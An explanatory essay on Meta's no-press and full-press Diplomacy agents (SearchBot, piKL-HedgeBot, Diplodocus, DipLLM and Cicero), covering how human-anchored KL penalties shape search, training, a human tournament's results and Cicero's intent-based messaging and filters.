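No-press Diplomacy provides a more direct test than StarCraft of what a penalty does during play, because Meta's researchers built several agents that use the same networks and candidate moves but search differently. In most comparisons between these agents, programs played all seven countries.

### SearchBot: looking one turn ahead

The later agents build on SearchBot, which Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) presented in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. SearchBot has no KL penalty. Its imitation policy learned from 46,148 games on webdiplomacy.net, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings. On each turn, SearchBot works as follows:

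1. It lists the actions that each player is most likely to take under the imitation policy, usually five for every unit the player controls. A player with three units gets 15 candidates out of roughly 17,600 combinations.
2. It tries out combinations of these candidates. After each one, the imitation policy plays all seven countries for two or three more turns, and a value network trained on human games scores the resulting position.
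3. Regret matching, the relative of Hedge that DORA also uses, repeats this at least 256 times to approximate an equilibrium among the candidates.
4. SearchBot samples its move from its own policy in the last repetition.

The search improves only the current turn and leaves later turns to the imitation policy, but it made the agent much stronger. A single SearchBot among six DipNets averaged 51.1% of the score, while its imitation policy alone averaged 20.2%. An even share is 14.3%. In 116 anonymous games with people on webdiplomacy.net, SearchBot averaged 26.6% and ranked 17th of 901 players.

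Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses. One of them played each game against six copies of the same agent. Over 35 games per agent, their scores averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against SearchBot's imitation policy and 5.7% against SearchBot. They faced SearchBot last, so practice should have helped them most against it. However, six copies share conventions that an outsider doesn't know, which can lower the outsider's score even if the agent has weaknesses.

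An agent trained to exploit SearchBot did better. SearchBot was too slow to train against directly, so the exploiter trained against a faster network that imitates SearchBot. It scored at least 42% against six copies of that network, though SearchBot itself is probably harder to exploit.

### Adding the penalty

piKL-HedgeBot keeps the one-turn search but uses piKL-Hedge instead of regret matching. It has newer networks than SearchBot, considers up to 30 candidate actions per player and runs 512 repetitions. Jacob and colleagues compared it with two agents that use the same networks and candidates without a penalty. HedgeBot uses ordinary Hedge, and RMBot uses regret matching.

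To measure likeness to human play, they tested how well each agent predicted individual orders in 226 held-out human games. For strength, they first played 700 games at each setting with one agent among six copies of the imitation policy. They then drew all seven players at random from a pool of eight agents: five published ones, the new imitation policy, RMBot and piKL-HedgeBot at a single λ. The average scores were:

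| λ | Alone among six imitation policies | In the mixed pool | RMBot in the same pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% | 36.8% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| 0.001 | **52.7%** | **32.9%** | 31.3% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| 0 (HedgeBot) | 46.5% | 31.7% | 32.2% |

At λ = 0.1, piKL-HedgeBot predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy. Jacob and colleagues say it also scored 1.4 times as much as that policy, although its score of 21.1% is closer to 1.5 times an even share. At λ = 0.001, they report an advantage of about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy over search without a penalty.

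The penalty's clearer benefit is improved accuracy over unpenalized search. The gain in strength is less certain because λ = 0.001 was the best of five settings and led RMBot in the mixed pool by only 1.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7 on each score. Still, a small penalty did not make the agent weaker.

No setting was best for both strength and similarity to human play. The version that matched the imitation policy's accuracy in predicting human moves scored less than half as much as RMBot in the mixed pool. In chess and Go, search with a well-chosen penalty predicted human moves slightly better than imitation alone, but Jacob and colleagues found no clear improvement in prediction in Diplomacy.

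### Agents without a penalty still depend on human data

HedgeBot and RMBot have no penalty, but they can choose only from the same 30 likely human actions, and their value network learned from human games. The table therefore shows the effect of adding the penalty to agents already constrained by human data. It doesn't compare human-regularized planning with planning that uses no human data.

Gray and colleagues found that SearchBot far outscored its imitation policy even when it considered only two candidate actions. Much of the benefit of search may therefore come from choosing the best of a few ordinary human moves.

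### How Diplodocus trains

piKL-HedgeBot's imitation policy and value network learned from human games, without self-play. Diplodocus adds self-play using an algorithm that Bakhtin and colleagues call RL-DiL-piKL. It trains a *proposal network*, which suggests candidate actions, and a value network. Both start as networks trained on human games. A separate imitation policy serves as the anchor and never changes.

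On each turn of a training game:

1. The proposal network suggests candidate actions for each player.
2. DiL-piKL, the version of piKL with a mixture of λ values, searches among these candidates. The value network scores the resulting positions, and every simulated player pays a penalty for leaving the anchor.
3. Each player usually acts according to the policy for a randomly drawn λ. Occasionally, it tries a random candidate instead.
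4. Training moves the value network toward the expected scores from the search and the proposal network toward the policy for a randomly drawn λ.

The next games use the updated networks. As the proposal network improves, its list can include strong actions that people rarely play. The list then no longer keeps the agent close to human play as it did in piKL-HedgeBot, so the penalty matters more. Drawing λ at random keeps both humanlike and more calculated actions on the list and trains the value network on the positions that each kind of play produces.

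Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of Diplodocus, named for the λ values used in training. Diplodocus-Low used 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High used 0.01 and 0.1. When playing, both use the same mixture of four λ values to predict the other players and the same low λ to choose their own moves.

### Population scores

To compare the agents, Bakhtin and colleagues added each one separately to a population of eight baseline agents. They drew the seven players for each game at random from this population and kept 1,000 games that included the agent under test. These agents all have the same network architecture:

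| Agent | How it trained | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play from human networks, with the anchor | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play from human networks, with the anchor | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | Self-play from human networks, with candidates always from the imitation policy | 20% |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitation policy | 18% |
| DNVI | Self-play from human networks, with no anchor | 15% |
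| HedgeBot | Human games only | 14% |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% |

The standard errors are about one point. The published version of SearchBot scored 7%, but it uses older networks, so this isn't a direct comparison of search methods.

DNVI-NPU is a retrained version of HumanDNVI-NPU. It differs from DNVI in drawing its training candidates from the original imitation policy, and it scored five points more than DNVI. This suggests that a human candidate list can itself act as an anchor during self-play. Diplodocus scored eight or nine points more than DNVI-NPU, but training may not explain the whole difference, because the DNVI agents also use regret matching rather than DiL-piKL when they play.

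Bakhtin and colleagues also tested training and search separately. Using DiL-piKL instead of Hedge during play made little difference with networks trained only on human games, but it improved the score considerably with networks trained by RL-DiL-piKL. In another comparison, they gave differently trained agents the same search during play and tested each against six HedgeBots. Diplodocus-High still scored far more than DNVI and DORA. The anchor therefore seems to help most when the agent uses it in both training and play.

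### Accuracy during training

Bakhtin and colleagues also tracked how well the agents predicted orders in about 630 held-out human games. As training continued, DORA and DNVI moved away from human play, even though DNVI had started from networks trained on human games. Diplodocus-High still predicted human orders accurately as its score rose.

The accuracy test used the proposal networks, not the moves the full agents would choose after searching. This matters for Diplodocus-High because about half of its proposal network's training targets come from players with λ = 0.1, who stay fairly close to human play, while the agent itself acts at λ = 0.0001 after the first turn. The result shows that an anchor can keep a network humanlike through self-play, but the test didn't measure how humanlike the agent's own moves are.

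### Why a best response to imitation overfits

BRBot tests whether predicting people with the imitation policy is enough to play well against them. During its training, one player maximizes its reward with no penalty for departing from the imitation policy, while the other six follow that policy almost exactly. An agent trained this way learns to count on blunders that people rarely make, although a perfect best response would earn the highest possible score if people did play like the imitation policy.

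Suppose an agent can attack a neighbor's province. The attack gains 0.20 if the neighbor leaves the province unguarded and loses 0.05 otherwise. The imitation policy leaves it unguarded 30% of the time, but real players do so only 5% of the time. Against the imitation policy, the attack gains 0.025 on average, so the best response is to attack. Against real players, the attack loses about 0.038 on average.

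DiL-piKL can avoid this mistake because it predicts that players will usually avoid serious errors. If leaving the province unguarded lowers the neighbor's expected score by 0.20, the two player types in Diplodocus-High's training leave it unguarded only 2.7% of the time on average. The agent then predicts that the attack will lose and doesn't attack.

The same problem can affect the value network. A few players can sometimes stop a stronger one from winning by holding a *stalemate line*, a set of positions that the attacker can't break if they all defend correctly. Imitation policies may fail to hold the line, so a value network trained against them can overestimate the attacker's chances. Bakhtin and colleagues say that DiL-piKL leads to more accurate estimates in these situations.

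An agent's score can depend heavily on its opponents, as an earlier best-response agent by Gray and colleagues shows. It chooses the best action for the current turn, assuming that everyone else follows SearchBot's imitation policy. Against six copies of that policy, it scored 69.3%, compared with SearchBot's 52.7%. Against six SearchBots, however, it scored only 11.1%, while a single SearchBot scored 17.2% against six copies of the best-response agent.

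### DipLLM: training a language model on piKL's choices

Researchers have also used piKL to produce training data for a language model. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, on this data to play no-press Diplomacy without searching during the game.

DipNet first played 500 games. piKL-Hedge, with DipNet as the anchor, was then run on the positions from those games, and the results were used to train the language model. The model chooses orders one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already chosen. A player with ten units has roughly 10¹⁴ combinations of orders, but the model makes only ten successive choices, each from about 26 orders.

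The model scored well only when it was fine-tuned and did not choose all its orders at once. Against six DipNets, it scored 29.4% in that setup, 9.9% without fine-tuning, and 0.8% when it was fine-tuned to choose all its orders at once.

The training target, as printed, is similar to piKL's best policy but not identical. Xu and colleagues make the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q(a) + β · ln τ(a)), where β = 0.1 plays the role of λ, but piKL also divides the whole exponent by λ. Without that division, the earlier example with anchor probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 gives a nearly uniform policy of 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35, while piKL gives 0.33, 0.19 and 0.47. The training data probably compensates for this, because it contains actions that the search selected.

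In one-against-six games between agents from a mixed population, DipLLM had an average score of 23.0%, compared with 20.8% for Cicero's model. Neither used search, so these games did not test DipLLM against the complete Cicero agent. In a separate test, a single DipLLM without search scored 16.7% against Cicero, and adding a small search raised its score to 20.2%.

Xu and colleagues say that DipLLM needed only 1.5% of Cicero's training data. They estimated Cicero's total from its hardware use because the Cicero paper doesn't give an exact number. The comparison leaves out the text used to train Llama and the human games used to train DipNet. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning can be efficient once a capable language model and a human-trained Diplomacy policy are available. The researchers measured only DipLLM's results in games, not whether it plays like a person.

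### How the choice of opponents affects the results

Changing the pool of opponents can reverse the ranking of two agents. In the mixed pool that Jacob and colleagues used with λ = 0.001, the earlier best-response agent scored 16.1% and SearchBot scored 13.4%, although SearchBot did better head to head. Four of the eight agents in that pool played without search, and the best-response agent was especially good at exploiting them.

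The population used to test Diplodocus favors agents like Diplodocus. Five of the eight baselines use DiL-piKL, and one of these also trained through self-play with a piKL penalty. Two others search with regret matching, and the last plays a one-turn best response to the imitation policy. Diplodocus assumes every player uses DiL-piKL, so its predictions should fit most of this population unusually well. DORA would have scored better in a population with more copies of itself, as Bakhtin and colleagues found in 2021. In the later tournament with people, both versions of Diplodocus again finished ahead of BRBot and DORA, but their lead over BRBot was much smaller.

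A pool of agents also can't reproduce how people respond to each other over a whole game. SearchBot's imitation policy receives the current position and what has happened since the previous movement turn, but no earlier history. A person who survives an ally's betrayal may hold a grudge for years of game time. Three turns after a betrayal, an agent like SearchBot can respond only to its effects on the board. Betraying allies could therefore work better against a pool of agents than against people.

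## The Diplodocus tournament with human players

Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 no-press games, each with one agent and six human players. Diplodocus-High, Diplodocus-Low, BRBot and DORA played 50 games each. BRBot had learned a best response to the imitation policy, and DORA had learned by self-play without human data.

### How the games worked

The games ran from December 2021 to April 2022, according to the tournament page on webDiplomacy. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts, and 39 of them played at least five games. They had five minutes for each turn.

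Everyone knew that each game included an agent, but not which country it was playing. If they had known, the six people might have joined forces against it. Players were also anonymous to each other, so they couldn't use what they knew about each other's styles to decide whom to trust. The anonymity lasted only until the end of each game. One participant kept a public log of the agent's scores, so players could find out which account it used and study its past games.

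Each game began in 1901 on the game's calendar and, starting in 1909, had a 20% chance per year of ending immediately. The chance rose to 40% in 1913. Players knew these odds but not the end date. If they had known which turn was last, they could have attacked their allies on it without fear of retaliation. The agents had trained with the same rule.

The recruitment notice, webDiplomacy's *Paid Tournament Through Meta, Signups Open*, offered about $15 an hour through the contractor Appen. Bakhtin and colleagues chose hourly pay over prizes so that players would have less reason to collude. Players also received $10 for each game they completed. Their hourly pay stopped if they were eliminated, so the money rewarded survival but not a high score. A public ranking gave them some reason to try for a high score.

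The contractor mistakenly ended too many of the first 80 or so games between 1909 and 1911. Under the announced rule, about half of the games that reached 1909 should have ended by the start of 1911. Bakhtin and colleagues corrected the problem when they noticed it.

### Scores and ratings

The ranking covers the 43 players, including the four agents, who played at least five games. These are the top six, DORA and the player in last place:

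| Rank | Player | Elo rating | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| 2 | Person | 162 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| 4 | Person | 138 | 22% ± 9 | 7 |
| 5 | Person | 136 | 22% ± 3 | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |
| 43 | Person | −187 | 1% ± 1 | 7 |

Two people had higher averages than either version of Diplodocus, but one had played two games (35%) and the other only one (29%).

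The ratings adjust for the strength of each player's opponents and for the countries that player drew. Of two equally rated players in the same game, the one playing France could expect about 1.8 times the score of the one playing England, a larger ratio than the 1.4 that corresponds to the rating gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot.

The scores in each game add up to 100%, so we can calculate from the agents' averages that people averaged about 13%. Both versions of Diplodocus scored about twice the human average, and DORA scored about the same as people did. DORA's rating is lower than its average score might suggest, probably in part because it never played against a strong agent, whereas most people did.

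### What the error margins allow

Each margin in the table is one standard error. Two standard errors on either side of Diplodocus-High's average give a range of roughly 19% to 35%. This whole range is above an even share of 14.3%, but it also includes the averages of all three human players in the top six.

Diplodocus-High's lead over BRBot is just as uncertain, at 4 points with a standard error of about 5.7. If the true difference is 4 points, each agent would have to play about 400 games for the lead to reach two standard errors. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is much clearer, at 14 points with a standard error of 5.

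Bakhtin and colleagues say that the results do not conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, and that the tournament alone does not clearly separate it from BRBot. They conclude that Diplodocus played at least at the level of the experts in this group, which the data support. Wang (2023), in *Announcing the ICLR 2023 Outstanding Paper Award Recipients*, gives the paper an honorable mention and quotes a committee member who called the algorithm "competitive with humans".

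In a comment on a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, one of Cicero's developers cites an expert player who considered Diplodocus one of the five best no-press players in existence, and possibly the best. A participant writing in webDiplomacy's *Bot Talk* (2022) was also impressed, but thought Diplodocus was far from the level of chess programs.

### The agents played at different times

The two versions of Diplodocus most likely played the first 100 games, one after the other, and BRBot and DORA played the rest. This order is a weakness in the design that the standard errors don't account for. A member of the research team explained in a webDiplomacy forum post that the "baseline" bots played in the second half of the tournament, and the participant who kept the log had noticed a dramatic change in the agent's style around game 50.

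If so, nearly all the games that the contractor ended too early were Diplodocus games. It is hard to say whether this helped or hurt Diplodocus. A shorter game hurts an agent that is good at endgames but helps one that grows quickly and then overreaches.

The human players may have changed as well. By the second half, they had more practice at fast games against an agent, which would have made the games harder for BRBot and DORA. Tiredness would have made them easier. In February 2022, one frequent player wrote on webDiplomacy that the bot seemed to be getting much better, but also that they were playing worse, perhaps from playing too much. Assigning the agents to games in random order would have avoided these problems.

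In the same forum post, the research team said that the baseline bots couldn't beat strong humans. That claim is stronger than the published results support, at least for BRBot, which ranked above 36 of the 39 people in the table. Some participants found the agent much weaker in the second half, but it used one account for most of that period, so they may have been judging BRBot and DORA as one player.

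The agent's play was also uneven across countries, according to the participant's log. In early February, it scored above the human average with every country except Austria, where it did significantly worse. With Italy, its average score was almost three times that of the five top-scoring people.

### Strong play with a very small penalty

Both versions of Diplodocus used λ = 0.01 to choose their moves on the first turn and λ = 0.0001 after that, which is so low that the anchor hardly matters. On the first turn, an advantage of ten percentage points raises a move's probability as much as an advantage of 0.1 percentage points does later.

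The agents that did best in the tournament were therefore barely constrained to play like humans. They used the human model mainly to predict other players and to train their networks. The result is much more direct evidence for planning with a model of how people play than for keeping an agent's own play close to human play.

No agent in the tournament chose its moves at a high λ, and the plain imitation policy didn't take part. The results therefore can't show whether a stronger penalty would have lowered Diplodocus's score or raised it by making the agent easier for people to work with. The two versions of Diplodocus scored about the same, but that doesn't answer the question either, because they trained with different values of λ and then played with the same low value.

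The comparison with DORA shows that human data helped, but it doesn't show whether the benefit came from the starting networks, the training or the search, because Diplodocus differed from DORA in all three. BRBot, which used human data but was trained without a penalty on its own moves, scored 10 points more than DORA. Much of Diplodocus's 14-point lead over DORA may therefore come simply from using human data. The evidence that Diplodocus's more careful model of people works better than BRBot's comes mainly from the games between agents, where Diplodocus led by about 10 points.

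### What three experts thought

Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three Diplomacy experts to review games from the tournament without knowing which agent had played in them. Each expert received seven games per agent, one for each country, and no two experts saw the same games. They made these choices:

| Expert | Strongest | Most humanlike | Would most like to cooperate with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
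| 2 | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-Low |

All nine answers name a version of Diplodocus, which is encouraging. But three people choosing at random among the four agents would all pick one of the two versions of Diplodocus about one time in eight on any single question. The answers to the three questions also aren't independent, since Experts 2 and 3 each named one agent for all three. They may have preferred the agent that had played best in the games they saw.

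The experts disagreed sharply about Diplodocus-Low. Expert 1 called its strength exceptional and admired how it fought back from losing positions, and Expert 3 thought it was very strong. Expert 2 called it very weak and said it often abandoned its own position for questionable adventures. In one game as England, it had units in Portugal while Germany held Edinburgh, one of England's home centers.

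These opinions could all be fair, because each expert was describing different games. With only seven games per agent, one or two very bad games can easily decide the verdict. If all three had reviewed the same games, we could tell whether they disagreed about what good play is or had just seen games in which the agent played better or worse.

Expert 1's answers best illustrate the difference between being humanlike and being a good partner. The expert found Diplodocus-High the most humanlike agent, "a boring human, but a human nonetheless", but also the one they would *least* like to work with. It seemed to play only for itself. When another country attacked, it accepted the fight and did little to find help. Expert 1 added that many great no-press players do the same, so an agent could learn this by imitating good players.

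Expert 2 saw Diplodocus-High cooperate very well as Turkey and sometimes let a weak ally survive when it could easily have taken the ally's centers. In other games, it fought everyone at once. Expert 3 thought it cooperated well but couldn't adapt when a player rejected its favored alliance. It kept proposing the same one, sometimes to a player who was attacking it.

Experts 1 and 3 liked how Diplodocus-Low signaled to possible allies and supported their units. But Expert 1 noticed that it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, which sometimes undid its good work before it could benefit. The one-turn search may be the cause, since it doesn't commit the agent to a plan and an alliance lasts only as long as the value network favors it. Expert 2 found the agent's cooperation poor and many of its support orders meaningless.

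The complaints about the other two agents were more consistent. BRBot constantly sent friendly signals to every other country, which Expert 1 pointed out is no better than signaling to none. Expert 3 said some of its support orders even suggested that other players were welcome to take its supply centers. All three experts criticized DORA for starting fights it could not sustain. According to Expert 1, it also failed to account for other players' vindictiveness. In one game as Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack, a natural mistake for an agent that had only ever played with copies of itself.

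### Likeness and cooperation remain largely unmeasured

The tournament provides much weaker evidence about how humanlike the agents' play was than about how strong it was. The experts ranked four programs and no human games, so their answers don't show that they would have mistaken any program for a person. Bakhtin and colleagues did not report how often the agents' moves in these games matched the moves people would have played.

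If Diplodocus did seem human, the main reason was more likely its proposal network than the penalty on its final choice of moves, because λ was so low. The network had learned partly from more humanlike play. But the agent did not always play like a person, and Expert 3 praised Diplodocus-Low for some moves that they would not expect from a human but that were stronger than a human's.

Scores are also an imperfect measure of cooperation. An agent needs allies to do well in Diplomacy, so a high average suggests that people were willing to work with it, or at least that it could exploit the openings they left, but its allies don't necessarily benefit. In games with Diplodocus-High, the six people averaged about 12% each, compared with 14.5% in games with DORA. Expert 1 said they would love to have DORA in a game because its bad play would make winning much easier.

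A count of effective support orders between the agents and people, like the one Paquette and colleagues made for DipNet, would have been more direct evidence. Bakhtin and colleagues did not report such a count, so it is unclear how much of Diplodocus's success came from working with people and how much from better tactics.

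## How Cicero plans from a conversation

Diplodocus had to infer other players' plans from the board, whereas Cicero can also discuss plans with them. Cicero keeps the piKL approach, but its anchor policies depend on the messages as well as the board, and its plan determines what it writes to other players.

Bakhtin and colleagues built Cicero mainly from a planner that chooses moves and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that writes messages. Both learned from webDiplomacy data covering 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included a total of 12.9 million messages. Cicero updates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest plan.

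### Anchors that depend on the conversation

Cicero first predicts what people would usually do given the board and the messages so far. For this step, the team trained a second language model to predict the orders of all seven players from one player's point of view, using only the conversations that player took part in. Team members answering questions online as MetaAI_Official in December 2022 said the model's input has room for only a few turns of dialogue.

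An imitation policy that depends on messages is easy to manipulate. In one position from Bakhtin and colleagues, the model gives England a 94% probability of convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium instead, although England never agreed to this, and the model now gives Belgium 85%. In human games, players usually write such thanks only after a real agreement, so the model has learned that the thanks predict the move. Meta AI's blog post announcing the agent, *CICERO* (2022), illustrates the same weakness with a player who talks an agent into leaving Paris.

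The planner corrects for this by also estimating each move's value. For each player, it samples 30 actions from the dialogue model and takes 30 more from a policy trained by self-play, which can produce strong moves that people rarely make. It then keeps up to 35 actions that the dialogue model rates as most likely. According to the team, Cicero can also evaluate an unexpected move that another player suggests, and will play it if it is good.

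### Predicting one player at a time

Diplodocus runs a single search for all seven players, which in full-press games would treat private conversations as public. If Cicero, playing Italy, tells Austria that it will move to Venice, a simulated France should not be able to respond to that message.

Cicero runs a separate search for each of the other players. In each search, Cicero and that player adjust their policies over 256 repetitions of DiL-piKL, with anchors based on their conversation. The self-play policy, which uses no dialogue, supplies moves for the remaining five players. Each search yields a prediction for one player.

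The searches use six equally likely values of λ, from 0.001 to 0.3. Cicero raises all six when the position is volatile and lowers them when it is settled, because the team had noticed informally that people seem less sensitive to small differences in value when the outcome is uncertain.

Cicero's predictions take into account how much a player would gain by breaking a promise, although it has no lie detector. Suppose England promises to leave the English Channel, and the anchor then gives a 90% chance that it leaves and a 10% chance that it attacks. With the rest of the position held fixed, the six-value mixture predicts an attack about 60% of the time if attacking would raise England's expected score by 5 percentage points, and about 30% of the time if the gain would be only half a point. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) later used Cicero's value function to look for deceptive proposals directly.

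### From predictions to a move

The separate predictions miss agreements between other players. Suppose France plans to attack either Ruhr or Munich, and Germany has privately agreed to support the attack. Cicero doesn't know which province they chose, so it predicts a 50% chance of each province for each player. If it treated the two players' choices as independent, it would expect the support to fail half the time.

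To correct this, Cicero samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' actions from its predictions and gives each combination a weight:

w = π_RL(combination) / product of π_RL(each player's action)

Here π_RL is the self-play policy, which has learned which actions tend to go together. Suppose it also gives each province a probability of 0.5, but has France and Germany match 90% of the time. Each matching combination then has a probability of 0.45, compared with 0.25 if the players chose independently, so its weight is 0.45/0.25 = 1.8. Each mismatched combination gets a weight of 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. After weighting, the two players match 90% of the time.

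Cicero then chooses the action a with the highest value of

u(a) + λ · ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003

where u(a) is Cicero's expected score against the weighted combinations and τ(a) is the probability of the action under its own anchor. This is the usual piKL objective for an agent that must commit to one action, because always playing a has a KL divergence of −ln τ(a) from the anchor. Committing to one action also helps Cicero keep its messages consistent with its moves.

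At this λ, an action ten times rarer than another in human play must be worth about 0.7 percentage points more for Cicero to prefer it. For Diplodocus after the first turn, the figure was about 0.02 points. Cicero's own moves are therefore anchored to human play 30 times as strongly, but the penalty is still small, since even an action a thousand times rarer needs an advantage of only 2.1 points.

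By the same arithmetic, a false message could change a close decision but couldn't easily lead Cicero into a serious blunder. In the Norway example, even if the thanks for Belgium left Norway with a probability of only 10%, Cicero would still go to Norway if that were worth at least 0.64 points more than Belgium.

### Three replies to one offer

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the planner with a position in which Cicero, as France, is fighting England, and both would benefit from stopping. Cicero proposes a truce so that England can focus on Russia and France on Italy. The board is the same in all three cases, but England's reply changes the plan:

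| England's reply | Cicero's prediction or assessment | Cicero's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet returns to the North Atlantic | England withdraws to the North Sea 85% of the time | Withdraw the fleet and start moving armies away from the coast |
| Refuses, because it doesn't trust Cicero | England attacks about 90% of the time | Attack Edinburgh with the fleet and keep the armies on the coast |
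| Agrees to leave, but only if Cicero also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland | Leaving Kiel and Holland would make Cicero too vulnerable | Withdraw the fleet but keep the armies on the coast |

In the first two cases, the reply changes the anchor, which changes the prediction and then Cicero's best move. The third reply is a request for a concession to which the planner assigns a low value. Suppose the reply made leaving Kiel and Holland 50 times as likely as staying under Cicero's own anchor. The penalty would then favor leaving by about 1.2 percentage points, so Cicero would still stay if leaving lowered its expected score by more than that. The example shows how the mechanism works, but not how often Cicero judges such offers correctly.

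### How messages got their intents

The planner outputs a set of orders, which Cicero has to turn into English. It does this through an *intent*, the planned actions of the speaker and the recipient. Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the actions that both players would most likely take, in this turn and the next few, if they exchanged no more messages.

To learn the connection between intents and language, the dialogue model needed an intent for each of the 12.9 million human messages. The players' actual moves would have been poor labels, since a player may have been lying or may have changed plans after a later message. The team instead labeled each message with predicted moves:

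1. They trained an intent model to predict moves from the board and the dialogue, leaving out the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest. To find those turns, they used a dialogue model to estimate how likely someone was to write something like "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn.
2. For each message, they cut off the conversation at that point, so later changes of plan couldn't affect the label.
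3. They added two invented messages in which both players confirmed that they had entered the orders. This led the model to predict the moves under discussion, as if the players had agreed on them.

The team checked the labels on 194 messages they had matched with orders by hand. A basic version of the intent model predicted the right orders for 77% of them. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87%, adding the invented confirmations raised it to 93%, and removing dishonest turns raised it to 97%. That last gain is only about eight messages, so the benefit of the "truthful" subset is less certain than the overall improvement.

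The dialogue model then learned to reproduce each human message from its intent, the board and the earlier conversation. During a game, the planner supplies the intent instead. Some newer negotiation agents similarly separate strategic intent from wording. One is the agent in *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark for trade talks between language models, where a program checks proposals against that intent before the agent signs.

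### What Cicero asks for

Cicero's own part of the intent is the move it currently plans to make. This makes its messages more honest and helps with coordination, but it can also reveal an attack to the victim. Hostile intents cause a second problem. People rarely announce their attacks, so the dialogue model was trained on few examples of such messages.

The recipient's part is more like a request than a prediction. Cicero considers only actions that are at least a tenth as likely as the recipient's most likely action, according to both the planner's prediction and a model of what people propose in conversation. It then chooses the one that would help Cicero most.

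Suppose both models give the recipient's top three actions probabilities of 50%, 20% and 3%. The third may be ideal for Cicero, but it falls below the 5% cutoff, so Cicero asks for whichever of the first two is better for itself. The planner's predictions account for players who mostly seek reward, so actions that benefit the recipient are also likely to pass the cutoff. For later turns, an imitation model fills in the moves without planning.

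### Did intents improve the messages?

Two expert players rated messages from three versions of the dialogue model in 126 game situations. The messages had not yet gone through Cicero's filters. The table also gives *perplexity*, a measure of how well each model predicts human messages, where lower is better:

| Information given to the model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
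|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% | 8.02 |
| Dialogue and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 7.94 |
| Dialogue, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 7.70 |

Most of the improvement in consistency with the board came from showing the model the board. Intents mainly helped the messages match the plan. Even the full model produced a high-quality message in only 47 of the 126 situations, though a message had to be notably good compared with an average human's to count as high-quality. The raters belonged to the research team but did not know which model had written each message. They had also picked the situations for being interesting, so the percentages may not apply to routine messages.

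### The filters

Cicero generates several messages and rejects those that fail any of a series of checks, mainly for nonsense, conflicts with the intent and strategic mistakes.

**Nonsense.** Sixteen classifiers learned to distinguish human messages from corrupted ones, such as messages with the wrong province or a miscounted number of armies. Together they detected 83% of the nonsense in an evaluation set of 362 messages. On the set used to tune them, they caught 90% of the nonsense but flagged 63% of all messages, including more than half of the sensible ones. Cicero can tolerate these mistaken rejections because it can generate another message. In its games with people, the classifiers rejected 53% of the messages they checked.

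The second filter removes messages that conflict with Cicero's intent (its planned action). It estimates the probability of that action before and after adding the new message to the conversation, and Cicero discards the message if it makes the action noticeably less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages, only 20 contradicted their intent, and the filter caught 13 of them (65%). It wrongly rejected 24% of the other messages. The team also used this set to choose the filter's threshold, so performance on new messages could be worse.

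To avoid sending messages that would be strategic mistakes, Cicero predicts how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidate messages and what its own planned move would then be worth. If the best and worst messages differ enough in value, it removes the bottom three and picks at random from the rest. The threshold was set so that this would happen about 15% of the time. In a test on 127 scenarios, experts preferred the accepted message to the rejected one 62% of the time.

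The third filter can stop Cicero from revealing an attack, because a warned victim would defend and make the attack less valuable. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes this as filtering to conceal hostile plans, although the dialogue model is conditioned on the move Cicero intends.

Simpler rules remove repeated, very short or offensive messages. Some mistakes still get through. Playing Austria in a test game, Cicero asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move.

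Better messages did not improve Cicero's scores in simulated games. Cicero scored 32.0% when it played against six imitation agents that could also send messages. It scored 35.5% without intents and filters, and 35.8% without the nonsense classifiers, but only 13.7% when it sent no messages. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the imitation agents associate frequent messages with friendship, so they respond mainly to how much Cicero writes rather than to the content. People are probably less tolerant of nonsense, but the team did not test a version without intents on human players, partly because they expected it to be frustrating to play with.

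### Self-play without conversations

Both the planner and the filters use a value function to estimate the expected score from each position. Human games alone provide too little data to train a very accurate one, so the team added self-play with a human anchor, as it had for Diplodocus. But simulating conversations in every training game would have required a huge amount of computation.

Bakhtin and colleagues avoided this cost with Correlated and Shared piKL, or *CoShar piKL*. It replaces the players' separate anchors with one joint anchor, an imitation policy for the combined actions of all seven players. This policy sees no messages, but in the human games it learned from, players had often coordinated their moves by talking. The joint probabilities therefore capture some of the effect of those conversations. For a combination of actions a, the CoShar formula is

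π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Σ Q_i(a_i) / λ )

where the sum adds up the expected rewards of all the players.

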